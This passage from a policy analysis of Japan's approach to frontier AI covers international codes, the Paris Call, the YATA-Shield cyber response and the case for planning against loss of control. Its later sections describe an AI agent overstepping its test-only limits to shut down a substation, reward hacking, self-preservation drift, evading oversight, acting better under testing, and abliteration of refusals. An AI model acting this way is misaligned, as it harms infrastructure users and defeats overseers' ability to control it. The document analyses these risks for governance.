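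Work on present harms and work on catastrophic risk mostly don't compete for staff. The police lead on fraud, the communications ministry on false information, and the Children and Families Agency on young people, while the Cabinet Secretariat leads on cyber defence. The Cabinet Office is the most likely bottleneck, since it leads on the AI safety institute, the review of the AI Promotion Act, help for people harmed by AI, and creators' pay. Even there, the intellectual property secretariat is separate from the science and technology secretariat that drafts AI strategy. However, fraud and CBRNE terrorism share one police measure in the plan, and a police cyber expert can work on only one of them at a time.

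Spending is harder to judge because the plan has no budget for individual measures. At the November 2025 meeting, Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, called for numerical targets for safety, with the budgets and staff of foreign safety institutes as benchmarks. Without such figures, nobody can show that money spent on testing models would otherwise have gone to victims of fraud.

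The critics' case is stronger on legislation. The revision of the AI Promotion Act outlined in November 2026 would introduce penalties for high-performance services, while the code meant to protect creators has none. But whether the revision covers a service would depend partly on its number of users in Japan, a test that suits deepfakes and scams at least as well as a dangerous model that few people can use.

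Political attention does not seem to have been a fixed quantity in 2026, since work on present harms and work on frontier AI advanced together. Within about ten weeks that summer, the government adopted the intellectual property plan, drafted its guidance on voices, adopted a second AI plan with new measures on frontier AI, and presented the principle code. Work on present harms might still have gone faster without frontier AI on the agenda.

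People who take severe risks seriously also reply that the same tools can address both present harms and severe risks. The argument works well for incident reporting. Under the July plan, the AI Strategic Headquarters is to collect information on risk incidents from ministries and companies, and the same system could handle reports of a voice cloned for a scam or an AI agent that ignored an order to stop. Ikegai also asked the government to monitor whether companies follow its guidelines, especially companies that provide models or whose AI greatly affects people's lives. Such monitoring would help with both kinds of harm.

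The case is weaker for evaluation. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2025 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2025) notes that J-AISI, the safety institute, has published a guide to the risks that testers should look for. In the July plan, ministers say that tools against false information will also strengthen Japan's ability to evaluate AI. Staff and computing power can be shared, but an engineer who can spot a synthetic voice can't necessarily tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and testing models won't settle whether the illustrator should be paid.

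## The case for governing advanced AI through international rules

Japan's AI safety institute could learn to test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen but never get access to the most advanced models, because the companies that build them are mostly in the United States and China. Prime ministers from Fumio Kishida to Sanae Takaichi have therefore tried to shape the rules those companies follow everywhere. The international texts Japan has agreed to also describe severe risks in more detail than its AI Promotion Act does.

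### Why a country with few frontier developers looks abroad

CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, argues that one country's rules can't contain dangerous AI. No country has a monopoly on developing AI, so strict rules in one place leave developers elsewhere free to build dangerous systems, whose effects could reach the whole world. CeSIA uses the United States as its example, but the argument is stronger for Japan, because a strict Japanese law would cover almost none of the leading laboratories, many of which a strict American law would cover.

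Suppose a company in California trains a model that can find flaws in the software that runs electricity grids. It keeps the model for its own staff, but thieves steal a copy and use it against a Japanese power company. Japan's revised AI law probably wouldn't cover the model, because it has no users in Japan. A rule that the company followed at home on testing its models or guarding them against theft might have prevented the attack. Japan can help negotiate such a rule internationally, though it can't impose one.

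International rules could also give Japan information it can't compel developers to disclose. If a developer publishes how it tests its models to follow a shared code, Japanese officials can read that information. Companies may also be more willing to fill in one shared questionnaire than a different one for each government.

Supporters think Japan is well placed to broker such rules. Some precedent supports Arisa Ema's argument that Japan could mediate between American innovation and European regulation. In April 2016 Takaichi, then communications minister, proposed to her G7 counterparts in Takamatsu that they discuss common principles for AI development, and that work contributed to the principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted in 2019. International rules can also shape Japan's domestic ones, because the AI Promotion Act requires the government to issue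 guidelines in line with international norms.

The weakness of international rules is that governments and companies can easily make promises to each other that are hard to enforce. The rules work only if they change what developers do and if developers' home governments take part.

### The Hiroshima AI Process, May to December 2023

The G7 leaders started the process in Hiroshima on 20 May 2023, when they told their ministers to set up talks on generative AI by the end of the year. Their communiqué suggested governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use as topics, but not severe risks such as weapons or loss of control. When the OECD surveyed the seven governments that summer, disinformation and the manipulation of opinion were among the risks they named most often.

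Ministers agreed on 7 September to draft principles and a code for developers. On 9 October Kishida, then prime minister, promoted the plan at a United Nations internet forum in Kyoto, and on 30 October the leaders published both documents. The code of conduct, for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", has the same eleven points as the guiding principles, with instructions under each. Under the code, developers should test their systems before and after release, watch for misuse, publish what the systems can and can't do, share information about incidents, protect the models against theft and set up risk management. The other points cover labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, work on problems such as climate change, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

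The severe risks are under the first point. Developers commit to pay attention, "as appropriate", to:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including cases where AI makes them easier for people outside governments to develop or use
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software
- systems that can control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure
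- models that copy themselves or train other models
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction across a whole city, field of activity or community

Two more items cover bias and privacy, and threats to democratic values, including disinformation.

Much of this list came from promises that seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made to the White House in July 2023. In very similar words, they had agreed to test for weapons and cyber capabilities, control of physical systems and self-replication. The code therefore asked the leading laboratories for little they had not already promised. It added the backing of seven governments and the European Union, and it offered the same commitments to companies that had made none.

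The code sets no measurable level of risk at which a developer must stop. Its closest reference to loss of control is self-replication, and it does not mention models that deceive their operators or resist shutdown.

On 1 December the ministers agreed on a wider package, which the leaders endorsed five days later. It included the OECD's report, the code, plans for joint projects, and a version of the principles for everyone who uses or supplies AI, which added a twelfth point on trustworthy and responsible use. In May 2024 Kishida launched a Friends Group, through which 49 countries and regions supported the process. Members take on no duties towards developers, so the group is better evidence of Japan's diplomatic reach than of safer AI.

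### Who filed a report

Without company reports, outsiders would have nothing to check against the code, so the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor it. The OECD tested a questionnaire in 2024, opened it in February 2025 and published the first reports that April. The questionnaire's seven parts follow the code, from how a company identifies risks to how it labels AI-generated content. Companies describe their own practices, and the OECD does not audit them.

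When the OECD reviewed the first round in September 2025, it had reports from twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Japanese companies including Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank also filed, as did a preparatory school. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers had not filed. The heavy Japanese turnout fits Kyoko Yoshinaga's point that Japanese firms follow non-binding directives, but few of these firms build frontier models.

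The answers are written in prose, which limits what a reader can learn. A company can truthfully write that experts test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons without saying what the experts found, how long they had for testing, or whether the company delayed a release as a result. An official in Tokyo would learn that a testing procedure exists, but little about whether it works.

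### Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

While the G7 was working on its code, the British government began a separate series of summits. The first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, dealt with the risks of frontier AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada helps shape global dialogue* (2023). In the Bletchley Declaration, the European Union and 28 countries, including Japan, the United States and China, wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second phrase is broader than the Hiroshima code's wording on self-replication. The declaration also defined frontier AI, so Japan had accepted a definition that its own July 2026 plan lacks.

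The texts from Seoul in May 2024 went furthest. Japan joined the leaders' declaration and, the next day, a ministerial statement on severe risks. The ministers' first main example was a model that meaningfully helps people outside governments make or use chemical or biological weapons. The second was a model able or inclined to evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without permission. This second example is close to the meaning of 制御の喪失 ("loss of control") in Takaichi's statement two and a half years later. The ministers also hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds, the levels at which a risk becomes severe, before the next summit.

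Also in Seoul, sixteen companies, none of them Japanese, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish their own risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

At the next summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Japan joined the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The statement was mainly about access, inclusion and the environment, and it contained neither the thresholds nor any wording on mass-casualty weapons or control. For the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the Indian hosts used the themes of people, planet and progress. Japan and Brazil led the working group on "safe and trusted AI", one of seven.

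| Text | Japan | Misuse | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code (October 2023) | Chaired the talks | Mass-casualty weapons, offensive cyber capabilities | Models that copy themselves or train others |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Joined | Cybersecurity and biotechnology; harm could be "catastrophic" | "Unintended issues of control" |
| Seoul ministerial statement (May 2024) | Joined | Chemical and biological weapons | Models that evade human oversight |
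| Paris statement (February 2025) | Joined | No mass-casualty weapons | None |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Stayed out | Cyberattacks and mass-casualty weapons | Loss of control |

Japanese leaders mostly used these occasions to promote the Hiroshima process. Kishida presented the code at Bletchley by video, three days after the G7 published it. At Seoul, again by video, he spoke about the Friends Group and Japan's new safety institute. At the UN's Global Dialogue in 2026, the Japanese speaker still put false information first among AI's risks. The texts Japan joined described more severe dangers than its representatives tended to emphasise.

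### The meeting of 9 November 2026

Takaichi changed the emphasis at a meeting hosted by the French government. President Emmanuel Macron had brought together about fifty people, in Paris and by video, to follow up on talks between political leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), which cited the French presidency, the leaders of eight other countries took part, along with the US Treasury secretary, the United Nations and the OECD. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the researcher Yoshua Bengio also attended.

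Japan had little time to prepare, as the French invitation came late in the previous week, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said, according to Jiji Press. He said the government accepted because it wanted to explain Japan's ideas and work. Takaichi had drawn criticism for missing a G7 leaders' video call on 2 October. This meeting began at 10 p.m. Tokyo time, half an hour later than that call.

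She named misuse and loss of control as security challenges whose effects crossed borders. She then said there could be various ways to make frontier AI safe, including different forms of oversight, and that countries should discuss how to combine innovation with a response to risk. In the statement that ASCII reproduced, she described the Hiroshima process as a common foundation for governing AI and promised to press other countries to put it into practice. She offered closer cooperation on risk assessment and information sharing, drawing on the safety institute's expertise, and said Japan would host an AI summit soon.

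The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives in full. Its signatories make three main commitments:

- **Evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for testing frontier models, concentrating on misuse in cyberattacks and mass-casualty weapons and on growing autonomy, including loss of control. They will publish findings that aren't sensitive in a standard format and put shared testing material in a public repository.
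- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose capabilities and known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, and have ways to shut down models under their control, even in training or internal use. Governments recognise the need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.
- **Warning.** Signatories will share information on serious cyber incidents and on incidents in which people have trouble controlling AI. Governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels.

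Developers also acknowledge the risk of abliteration, which means editing an open model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

The commitment on internal use is directly relevant to the stolen Californian model because it applies wherever the users are. But a shutdown mechanism would not have stopped the thieves, because the company would no longer control their copy.

Japan did not join. Kihara said the next day that the government was considering its response in light of international discussion and should not prejudge any particular approach at this stage. ASCII's wording allows for the possibility that Japan will join later, while El Balad, an Egyptian outlet, reported that Japan had decided not to sign.

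The obstacle is more likely to have been oversight than the risk wording, because Takaichi used much of that wording herself and Japan had accepted similar wording in Seoul. Signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, "under the oversight of those authorities". Japan had no authority with that power over frontier developers and was still deciding whether to create one. Macron may also have made Japan more cautious, because a Japanese minister could easily have heard his remarks as an invitation to adopt foreign law. In an interview mostly about protecting children, he said France would back European regulation and push others to follow, and that "the beginning" of frontier AI regulation was under way, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026).

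### Two lists of signatories

Japan appears in one official copy of the Paris Call but not another. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's copy adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan among the first to endorse the text.

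The shorter list is almost certainly right about Japan. It fits Kihara's account, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, still counted six countries on the evening of 10 November. The nine states on the Dutch list are France and the eight others whose leaders took part, so someone may have copied the list of participants. The wording also varies between copies. The Canadian copy calls for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds "verification".

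The lists also differ on Sakana AI, a Japanese company. The Canadian list includes it among ten corporate signatories, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch copy has nine and omits Sakana. If the Canadian list is correct, a company with a seat on the panel that advises Japan's government accepted the commitments that the government did not.

### Washington and the G7

France had first tried to get something similar through the G7, which it chaired in 2026. Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, held ministerial meetings in September and October to set up a high-level group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. She told the French Senate that the United States wanted to follow its own approach, would not join a statement with the other six members and asked to wait for the results of its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US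 did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), relaying Politico Europe.

An anonymous White House official called the plan vague and said the administration worried about needless bureaucracy. The official pointed instead to President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which brings together government and industry. After technology ministers met online on 20 October, France published only its own summary. It mentioned closer coordination and a possible high-level group but did not bind the other participants. France plans to try again in December.

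Le Hénanff's account suggests that Japan was willing to join a statement without the United States in October. That makes its caution in November harder to explain simply as deference to Washington. Neither Takaichi nor Kihara gave the American position as a reason. Germany and Italy are on neither list of signatories, so Japan wasn't the only G7 member to stay out.

The American refusal is still the biggest weakness in the case for international rules. Most of the companies that matter are American, and the Paris Call covers them only if they volunteer. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did China. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how effective the commitments can be without the two countries leading in AI. CeSIA's argument about developers in countries with laxer standards therefore applies to the Paris Call as well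 as to national laws.

### Do voluntary reports change what developers do?

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the content of the Paris Call, but he told Global News that without regulators to follow up "it will never work", because voluntary standards had not worked before. CeSIA criticised the Paris Call for lacking enforcement power, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared risk limits. Thirty months earlier, in Seoul, governments had wanted proposals on such limits.

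The evidence is more mixed than Martin-Bariteau allows, because voluntary promises can at least get some companies to write down what they will do. Under the Seoul commitments, companies were to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published theirs before Seoul. Meta, Amazon and xAI published frameworks or drafts in time for Paris or soon afterwards, although they faced no penalty for missing the deadline. Other signatories published nothing.

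Getting developers to report on time is harder. The Hiroshima code asks for a public report on every significant new release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a report on its testing about three weeks later, after criticism. That same month, the OECD published Google's answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire. A three-week delay matters little for a chatbot, but if a model could help someone attack a power grid, the report would come after the danger had started. It is hard to find a model that a developer has delayed because of the code.

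Defenders of voluntary reporting fairly point out that a published description of a company's safety work gives journalists, customers and the company's own staff something to compare with its conduct, and that a false description may expose the company to claims of deception. Companies new to this work probably gain the most, because reporting makes them decide who is responsible for each answer, but they are mostly not the companies with the most dangerous models.

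Reports would be more useful to Japan if they contained results as well as procedures. The Paris Call moves in that direction with its standard format for findings. But developers decide when outside testing is appropriate, and the French presidency's announcement includes no timetable or system of sanctions, according to Libnanews (2026).

### Can Japan lead without signing?

A country can refuse to sign an international statement and keep its influence. Britain started the summit series but, like the United States, refused to sign the Paris statement of February 2025. Its spokesman said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security, AFP reported. Britain agreed with much of the text and kept working with the other countries. In November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, was offering the British AI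 Security Institute's expertise and planning to put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews.

The comparison with Britain only partly helps Japan. Britain objected that a text was too weak on security, whereas Japan stayed out of one that addressed the security risks its prime minister had just described. That text also credited the Hiroshima process in its opening paragraphs. Japan's reason for staying out, that nobody should prejudge an approach, is hard to reconcile with Takaichi's promise to press other countries to use an approach Japan launched in 2023.

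A better defence of Japan's refusal to join the French-led text is that a host outside it may find it easier to bring Washington, Google and Meta into talks. The United States agreed to the Hiroshima code under President Biden. Japan can also exchange test methods and incident reports without signing anything. This defence is plausible, but it requires Japan to produce an alternative. An obvious candidate is a revised Hiroshima code with the Seoul wording on models that evade oversight, a duty to report incidents, and a shutdown mechanism like the one in the Paris Call.

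Japan could propose international rules at the planned AI summit. Takaichi gave no date, and the event will compete for attention with the next summit in the Bletchley series, which Switzerland is due to host in 2027. She has also placed the event under the "free and open Indo-Pacific", a foreign policy idea that Japan has promoted for a decade and that Beijing regards as aimed at China. China joined the Bletchley Declaration and is home to many of the frontier developers outside the United States. If China stayed away from the summit, those developers would be outside any rules Japan helped to write.

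## The case for treating advanced AI as a cyber and weapons threat

A criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service would ignore any rules that countries agreed to at a summit in Japan. Since the spring of 2026, the ruling party's cybersecurity politicians and much of the cabinet have treated frontier AI mainly as a national security matter. They want the state to protect power grids, banks and hospitals against AI-aided attacks now, and to give Japan's defenders the strongest models. Masaaki Taira, the former digital minister, leads this camp as chair of the Liberal Democratic Party's Headquarters for National Cybersecurity Strategy.

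The best argument for treating advanced AI as a cyber threat is that it could leave defenders much less time to respond. Large programs contain vulnerabilities, which are flaws that can let an intruder in. When someone finds one, the program's maker writes a patch, and every organisation that uses the program has to install it before an attacker exploits the flaw. Yoichi Iida, Japan's National Cyber Director, said in August that the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it could shrink to something like a hundredth or a thousandth of what it was (Latif, 2026, *Japan mulls over utilizing cutting-edge AI systems to counter cyberattacks*). At a hundredth, a month becomes about seven hours, which is too short for a company that installs patches every weekend.

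Restricting access to dangerous models would help only for a while. The party's proposal of 14 May cited a forecast that an open model, which anyone can download, would match the best restricted one within months. On this view, the government should use those months to find and fix security holes.

Treating advanced AI as a cyber threat doesn't require deciding whether an AI system could have aims of its own, because people already attack infrastructure. In *Japan Shifts to Proactive Cyberdefense*, Taira told Takenaka that a 2023 cyberattack stopped logistics at the port of Nagoya. He said it first looked like ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays, but that further investigation pointed to hackers working for a foreign power.

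### From Mythos to YATA-Shield

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. According to Asia Today, it found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and independently wrote working attack code. Anthropic said it had found thousands of flaws in important software. The company gave access only to selected organisations, including large technology firms and infrastructure operators, under Project Glasswing.

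The Liberal Democratic Party held an emergency meeting with Anthropic's representatives on 20 April, according to Kommersant's *Япония готовится к отражению кибератак со стороны ИИ типа Mythos*, citing the Asahi Shimbun. Around then, Japan's Financial Services Agency set up a framework for banks and officials to cooperate on the threat. On 12 May Takaichi told Hisashi Matsumoto, the digital minister, to prepare government measures as soon as possible, Jiji Press' *Japan's Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures* reported. Two days later Taira gave her the party's proposal, and she called the search for vulnerabilities "a race against time", according to Jiji Press' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"*.

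The party wanted to start with finance, because financial systems are closely connected and work in real time, and then move on to other infrastructure. It called the agency's framework a Japanese Project Glasswing and proposed adding a working group with members from IT companies and online finance. The party also wanted the state to have access to future models, including preview versions.

On 18 May, 41 days after Anthropic's announcement, ministries adopted Project YATA-Shield ("Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI"). On 22 May the Financial Services Agency and the Bank of Japan asked financial institutions to prepare for a surge in newly found software flaws and patches, according to Frontier Advisory & Consulting (2026), a firm that sells help with this work.

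The cyber threat had become part of general AI policy by 10 July, when the AI Strategic Headquarters met and approved the draft of the second AI Basic Plan. At the meeting, Takaichi described high-performance AI as a direct source of national strength that people might also misuse for cyberattacks, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. Three weeks later, the government's cybersecurity headquarters made YATA-Shield one of its two top priorities for the year.

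### What operators, software makers and ministries have to do

The government mostly wants infrastructure operators to do routine security work. In an alert of 18 May, nine government bodies asked executives to treat security as an investment and give it money and staff. They want operators to know what systems they run, control who can log in, keep backups, watch their networks and deal with known flaws they have left open. Officials cited the British AI Security Institute's evaluation of Mythos, which stresses the same basics, and American guidance on keeping essential services going while cut off from outside networks.

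Deciding what to fix first is harder. If AI finds flaws faster, an operator may receive dozens of patches at once, and a faulty patch can stop a control system, just as an intruder can. The alert recommends ranking flaws by severity, risk of attack and effect on the service, and setting up the decision process beforehand. Operators should also report incidents and warning signs to the National Cybersecurity Office through the ministry that supervises them.

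The health ministry's copy of the official outline, *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, says software makers should use AI to find flaws before they release a product and, after release, write patches quickly and get them to customers early. Government bodies have much the same duties as operators, and the cybersecurity office can audit them. Matsumoto told the July meeting that the government would use several AI models to check its important systems for vulnerabilities.

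The package also includes training, research and better use of AI by the police and the defence ministry. J-AISI, the safety institute, is to evaluate how well frontier models perform in cybersecurity and how easily people could misuse them, according to @IT's *Claude Mythosの登場に危機感 政府が新防衛構想「Project YATA-Shield」を始動* (2026).

Binding rules for operators came later. New standards for infrastructure, adopted on 31 July, cover sixteen sectors, and the lawyers Wataru Shimizu and Masato Ishikawa expect ministries to name the operators covered. Since 1 October, under a separate cyber defence law of 2025, designated operators must tell the government which systems they run and report serious incidents, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). The law also lets the police and the Self-Defense Forces disable hostile servers abroad before an attack. Until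 November 2027, the government won't have the power to collect communications data, which would help it find those servers.

Japan has therefore put enforceable duties on the likely victims of AI-aided attacks before putting any on AI developers, who still face no penalties under the AI Promotion Act.

Three days after the government adopted its package, Hirokatsu Sakamoto, a data scientist at the Daiwa Institute of Research, agreed in *今話題の Claude Mythos 騒動をまとめる* (坂本, 2026) that companies had to change their thinking and move faster, but argued that the essential defences were the same as before. He is largely right, and the alert supports him. But well-known defences that many neglect are much less useful when attackers need hours instead of weeks. If Mythos gave managers a reason to fix old problems, that was useful even if the model turned out to be less dangerous than they feared.

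### Frontier models as a defence

Japan both wants and fears frontier models because their skill at finding security holes can help defenders close them as well as help attackers exploit them. In the alert, officials said companies should assume that attackers will misuse high-performance AI and should actively use it to defend themselves. Iida called this defensive use "inevitable".

Japan can't leave the work to American companies that already have access. These companies will probably fix the operating systems and browsers that everyone uses, and Japan will receive those patches. But they have little reason to examine a payment system that one Japanese bank commissioned twenty years ago and nobody else runs. The bank, or someone it trusts, has to do that.

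In mid-May Japan's three largest banks were still seeking access to Mythos. Taira played down the problem, saying that some earlier models could find similar vulnerabilities. He was more worried about the future, when he expected developers to start offering their strongest models only to trusted partners, and said Japan must not be left out, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Mythos Response "Must Involve Big Tech"* (2026). He wanted the prime minister's office to work directly with the White House, because companies could not judge questions of diplomacy and security. The Japanese government obtained access to Mythos, according to PulseAugur's *Japan secures access to AI model Mythos for cyber defense*, a summary by a news aggregator.

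Taira thought Japan could win such access because its politicians had built trust with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and because it had avoided the EU's extensive regulation. That makes light regulation a way to bargain for access as well as an economic policy. Wanting to see a company's next model early also gives ministers a reason to hesitate before fining that company.

### When Washington can switch the model off

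In June 2026 the U.S. government temporarily ordered Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security risks. The order strengthened the argument in Tokyo for "AI Sovereignty", which the ruling party's white paper had called for that spring.

Taira compared the suspension to a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers carry oil from the Persian Gulf. He told Takenaka that countries that import oil could manage for a few months, whereas access to an AI model stops at once. He is right about the speed, though a company can often switch to another model more quickly than a country can replace its oil. But if the other good models also come from American companies, switching protects a Japanese user only from an order aimed at one supplier, not from a broader one.

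At the July meeting Yoshimasa Hayashi, the communications minister, named excessive dependence on foreign generative AI as a risk alongside cyberattacks. Taira prefers a narrower remedy than a fully Japanese AI system. He thinks Japanese companies have almost no chance against general models such as Google's Gemini, and that even a home-grown model would need imported chips and minerals. He wants Japan to stop other countries from controlling its choke points, and to build specialised AI for robots, medicine and defence. He accepts that Japan must use the American company Palantir's system for military data analysis because Japan plans joint operations with the United States, but he also wants a Japanese alternative.

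The Japanese start-up Sakana AI offers some evidence that a small company can compete in cybersecurity. In *Introducing Fugu-Cyber*, it reports its own figures for the model, with success rates of 86.9% on CyberGym and 72.1% on CTI-REALM, two tests of cybersecurity skill, and says this is comparable to Mythos Preview. Fugu-Cyber is an orchestration model, which coordinates other models, so the independence it gives Japan depends on who makes those models and who can cut off access to them.

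### What the security view delivered

The speed of the government's response is the strongest evidence for the security view. Ministers had a package six days after Takaichi asked for one, while the public debated creators' rights for years before the government offered a voluntary code.

Mythos was only one reason officials acted, and they could move quickly because they were adding a new threat to an existing system. The cabinet had warned about AI-aided attacks in its December 2025 cybersecurity strategy, as Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts New Cybersecurity Strategy* (2025) reported. The cyber defence law had already been passed, and ministries knew which industries they supervised.

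In November the government announced an emergency package worth $63 million, including a team that uses AI to test systems for vulnerabilities (Ofonagoro, *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks*, 2026). The package followed intrusions and data leaks at dozens of companies and government agencies (Associated Press, *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks*, 2026). Ministers might well have spent much of the money even if they had not feared frontier models.

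Weapons have received far less attention than hacking. The party's proposal and the YATA-Shield outline don't mention chemical or biological weapons, and the AI Basic Plan leaves AI-aided terrorism with such weapons to the police. One reason may be that the remedy for hacking, a campaign to install patches, wouldn't work against weapons. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help repair it, but a model that helps someone design a pathogen doesn't protect the people it infects. Vaccines, controls on laboratory materials and testing models before release might help instead.

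### An attacker with a tool

The main weakness of the security view is that it treats the danger as a hostile person using AI as a tool. The party's proposal has an annex on "highly autonomous AI" (高度自律型AI), but autonomy matters there because it makes an enemy's attack faster and larger. The same party's white paper, from a team on which Taira was deputy chair, instead describes AI as shifting "from a mere tool to an actor" that carries out tasks, in the wording of the Liberal Democratic Party's English overview.

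At the headquarters' first meeting, in September 2025, the then communications minister, Murakami, mentioned concerns that humans could become unable to control AI, according to Cabinet Office minutes. Nobody raised this at the July 2026 meeting, where the ministers who discussed severe risks talked about misuse. Takaichi put loss of control alongside misuse in November, but YATA-Shield predates that change.

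Suppose a power company follows the government's advice and gives an AI agent wide access to its network to look for flaws. The company tells the agent to work only on a test copy, but the agent finds it can learn more from the live system, enters it and shuts down a substation. This could happen without an attacker, even if the company's passwords and patches were all in order, because the company itself gave the agent access. In the alert, officials warn that using AI for defence could lead to information leaks and unintended use of data for training, but they do not mention an agent exceeding its instructions. As more companies follow the advice, more of these agents will be working inside important systems.

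Supporters of the security view can reply that good defences work against both human attackers and AI systems. Patching a vulnerability stops a runaway AI agent as well as a criminal gang, and a service that can run in isolation is safer from both. The power to disable hostile servers might even let the police stop a copy of an AI system that had escaped to a computer abroad, though lawmakers had human attackers in mind. Supporters can also say that hackers are a danger now, and that the government shouldn't delay known defences while researchers study a less familiar threat.

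The reply works well against an agent that attacks from outside. It is much weaker for the power company's own agent, which already has permission to be inside. For that case, Iida has said that humans must take part in the final decision. He also wants to automate more of Japan's cyber defence, because attackers may soon need only minutes. But a person who has only minutes to approve an agent's action may approve it without properly checking it. Iida gave no details of how the government would automate more while keeping humans in the final decision.

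## The case for planning against loss of control

The power company's agent shut down a substation without an attacker's involvement, but an engineer could still have switched the agent off. Some researchers in Japan want society to prepare for AI systems that nobody can switch off. The case for having the state do this requires only that loss of control could happen, that the warning might come late, and that the preparations would take years. It holds even if such systems are unlikely and wouldn't threaten everyone's life.

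### The argument in four premises

**AI systems are gaining autonomy.** In *AI White Paper 2.0*, the Liberal Democratic Party expects AI agents to take part in contracts, payments, transport and long-term care. Once an agent is allowed to do such work, people often stop checking each decision. Few people dispute that AI systems are gaining autonomy, and the government's growth strategy relies on it.

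**AI systems' goals may differ from the ones people intended.** Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding certain behaviour, and a system may learn to get the reward without doing what they wanted. In an example from *Life revolution scenario* (Yamakawa and Matsuo, 2023), an agent's reward depends on a number that a camera reads off a display, so the agent covers the display with a piece of paper showing a better number. Almost any goal also gives a capable system a reason to gather resources, avoid interference and keep running, because it can't finish its task if someone shuts it down. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

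Yamakawa and Matsuo go further and expect an advanced system to drift towards self-preservation even if its original goals were good for humanity. They support this mainly by reasoning, not by experiment. According to AI Safety 東京, a Tokyo group that hosted a talk on their paper, Yusuke Hayashi and Koichi Takahashi argue that a theoretical model of general intelligence naturally seeks more control over future states. A result about an idealised agent doesn't show that a product on sale behaves the same way. But the premise can hold without any drift, because if the power company rewards its agent for every flaw it finds, stopping the agent lowers its score.

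**People may not notice that an AI system is out of control, or may not be able to stop it in time.** On 9 April 2026 Yuko Harayama told the government's expert panel that people might become unable to act when a system exceeded human cognitive limits. She also warned that people who settle for plausible answers may lose the ability to ask deeper questions. Cabinet Office minutes record Kunihiro Tanaka, president of the cloud provider Sakura Internet, saying at the same meeting that AI was finding unknown bugs and attacking within tens of minutes of a firmware release. He was talking about cyberattacks, but a system acting without orders could work just as fast. Testing before release might miss the problem if the system could recognise a test and behave better during it.

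**Preparing late is much worse than preparing early.** To contain a runaway agent, officials would need a list of the services it runs in, a contact at the developer who can cut off its access, specialists who can work out what it is doing, and operators who can manage without it. Arranging all of this would take longer than an afternoon. The white paper similarly says that the usual practice of starting work on a law only after a serious accident "must be fundamentally reconsidered".

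Most of the disagreement is about whether agents will pursue harmful goals and whether people would detect and stop them. Suppose one person sees an even chance that some widely used agent will pursue a harmful goal, and an even chance that people would then fail to stop it, which gives a combined chance of one in four. A more sceptical person who puts each chance at one in ten gets one in a hundred. These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody can yet estimate either chance well. If the result could be a regional blackout, even one in a hundred would justify cheap measures such as incident reports and drills, but it is a much weaker reason to stop using agents.

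### Japan's alignment researchers

The best-known Japanese group working on this problem is the non-profit AI Alignment Network (ALIGN). Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Takahashi, of Keio University and the research institute RIKEN, chairs the group. Ryota Kanai, head of the neuroscience and AI company Araya, co-founded it, and its directors include Hayashi and Hiroshi Yamakawa of the University of Tokyo.

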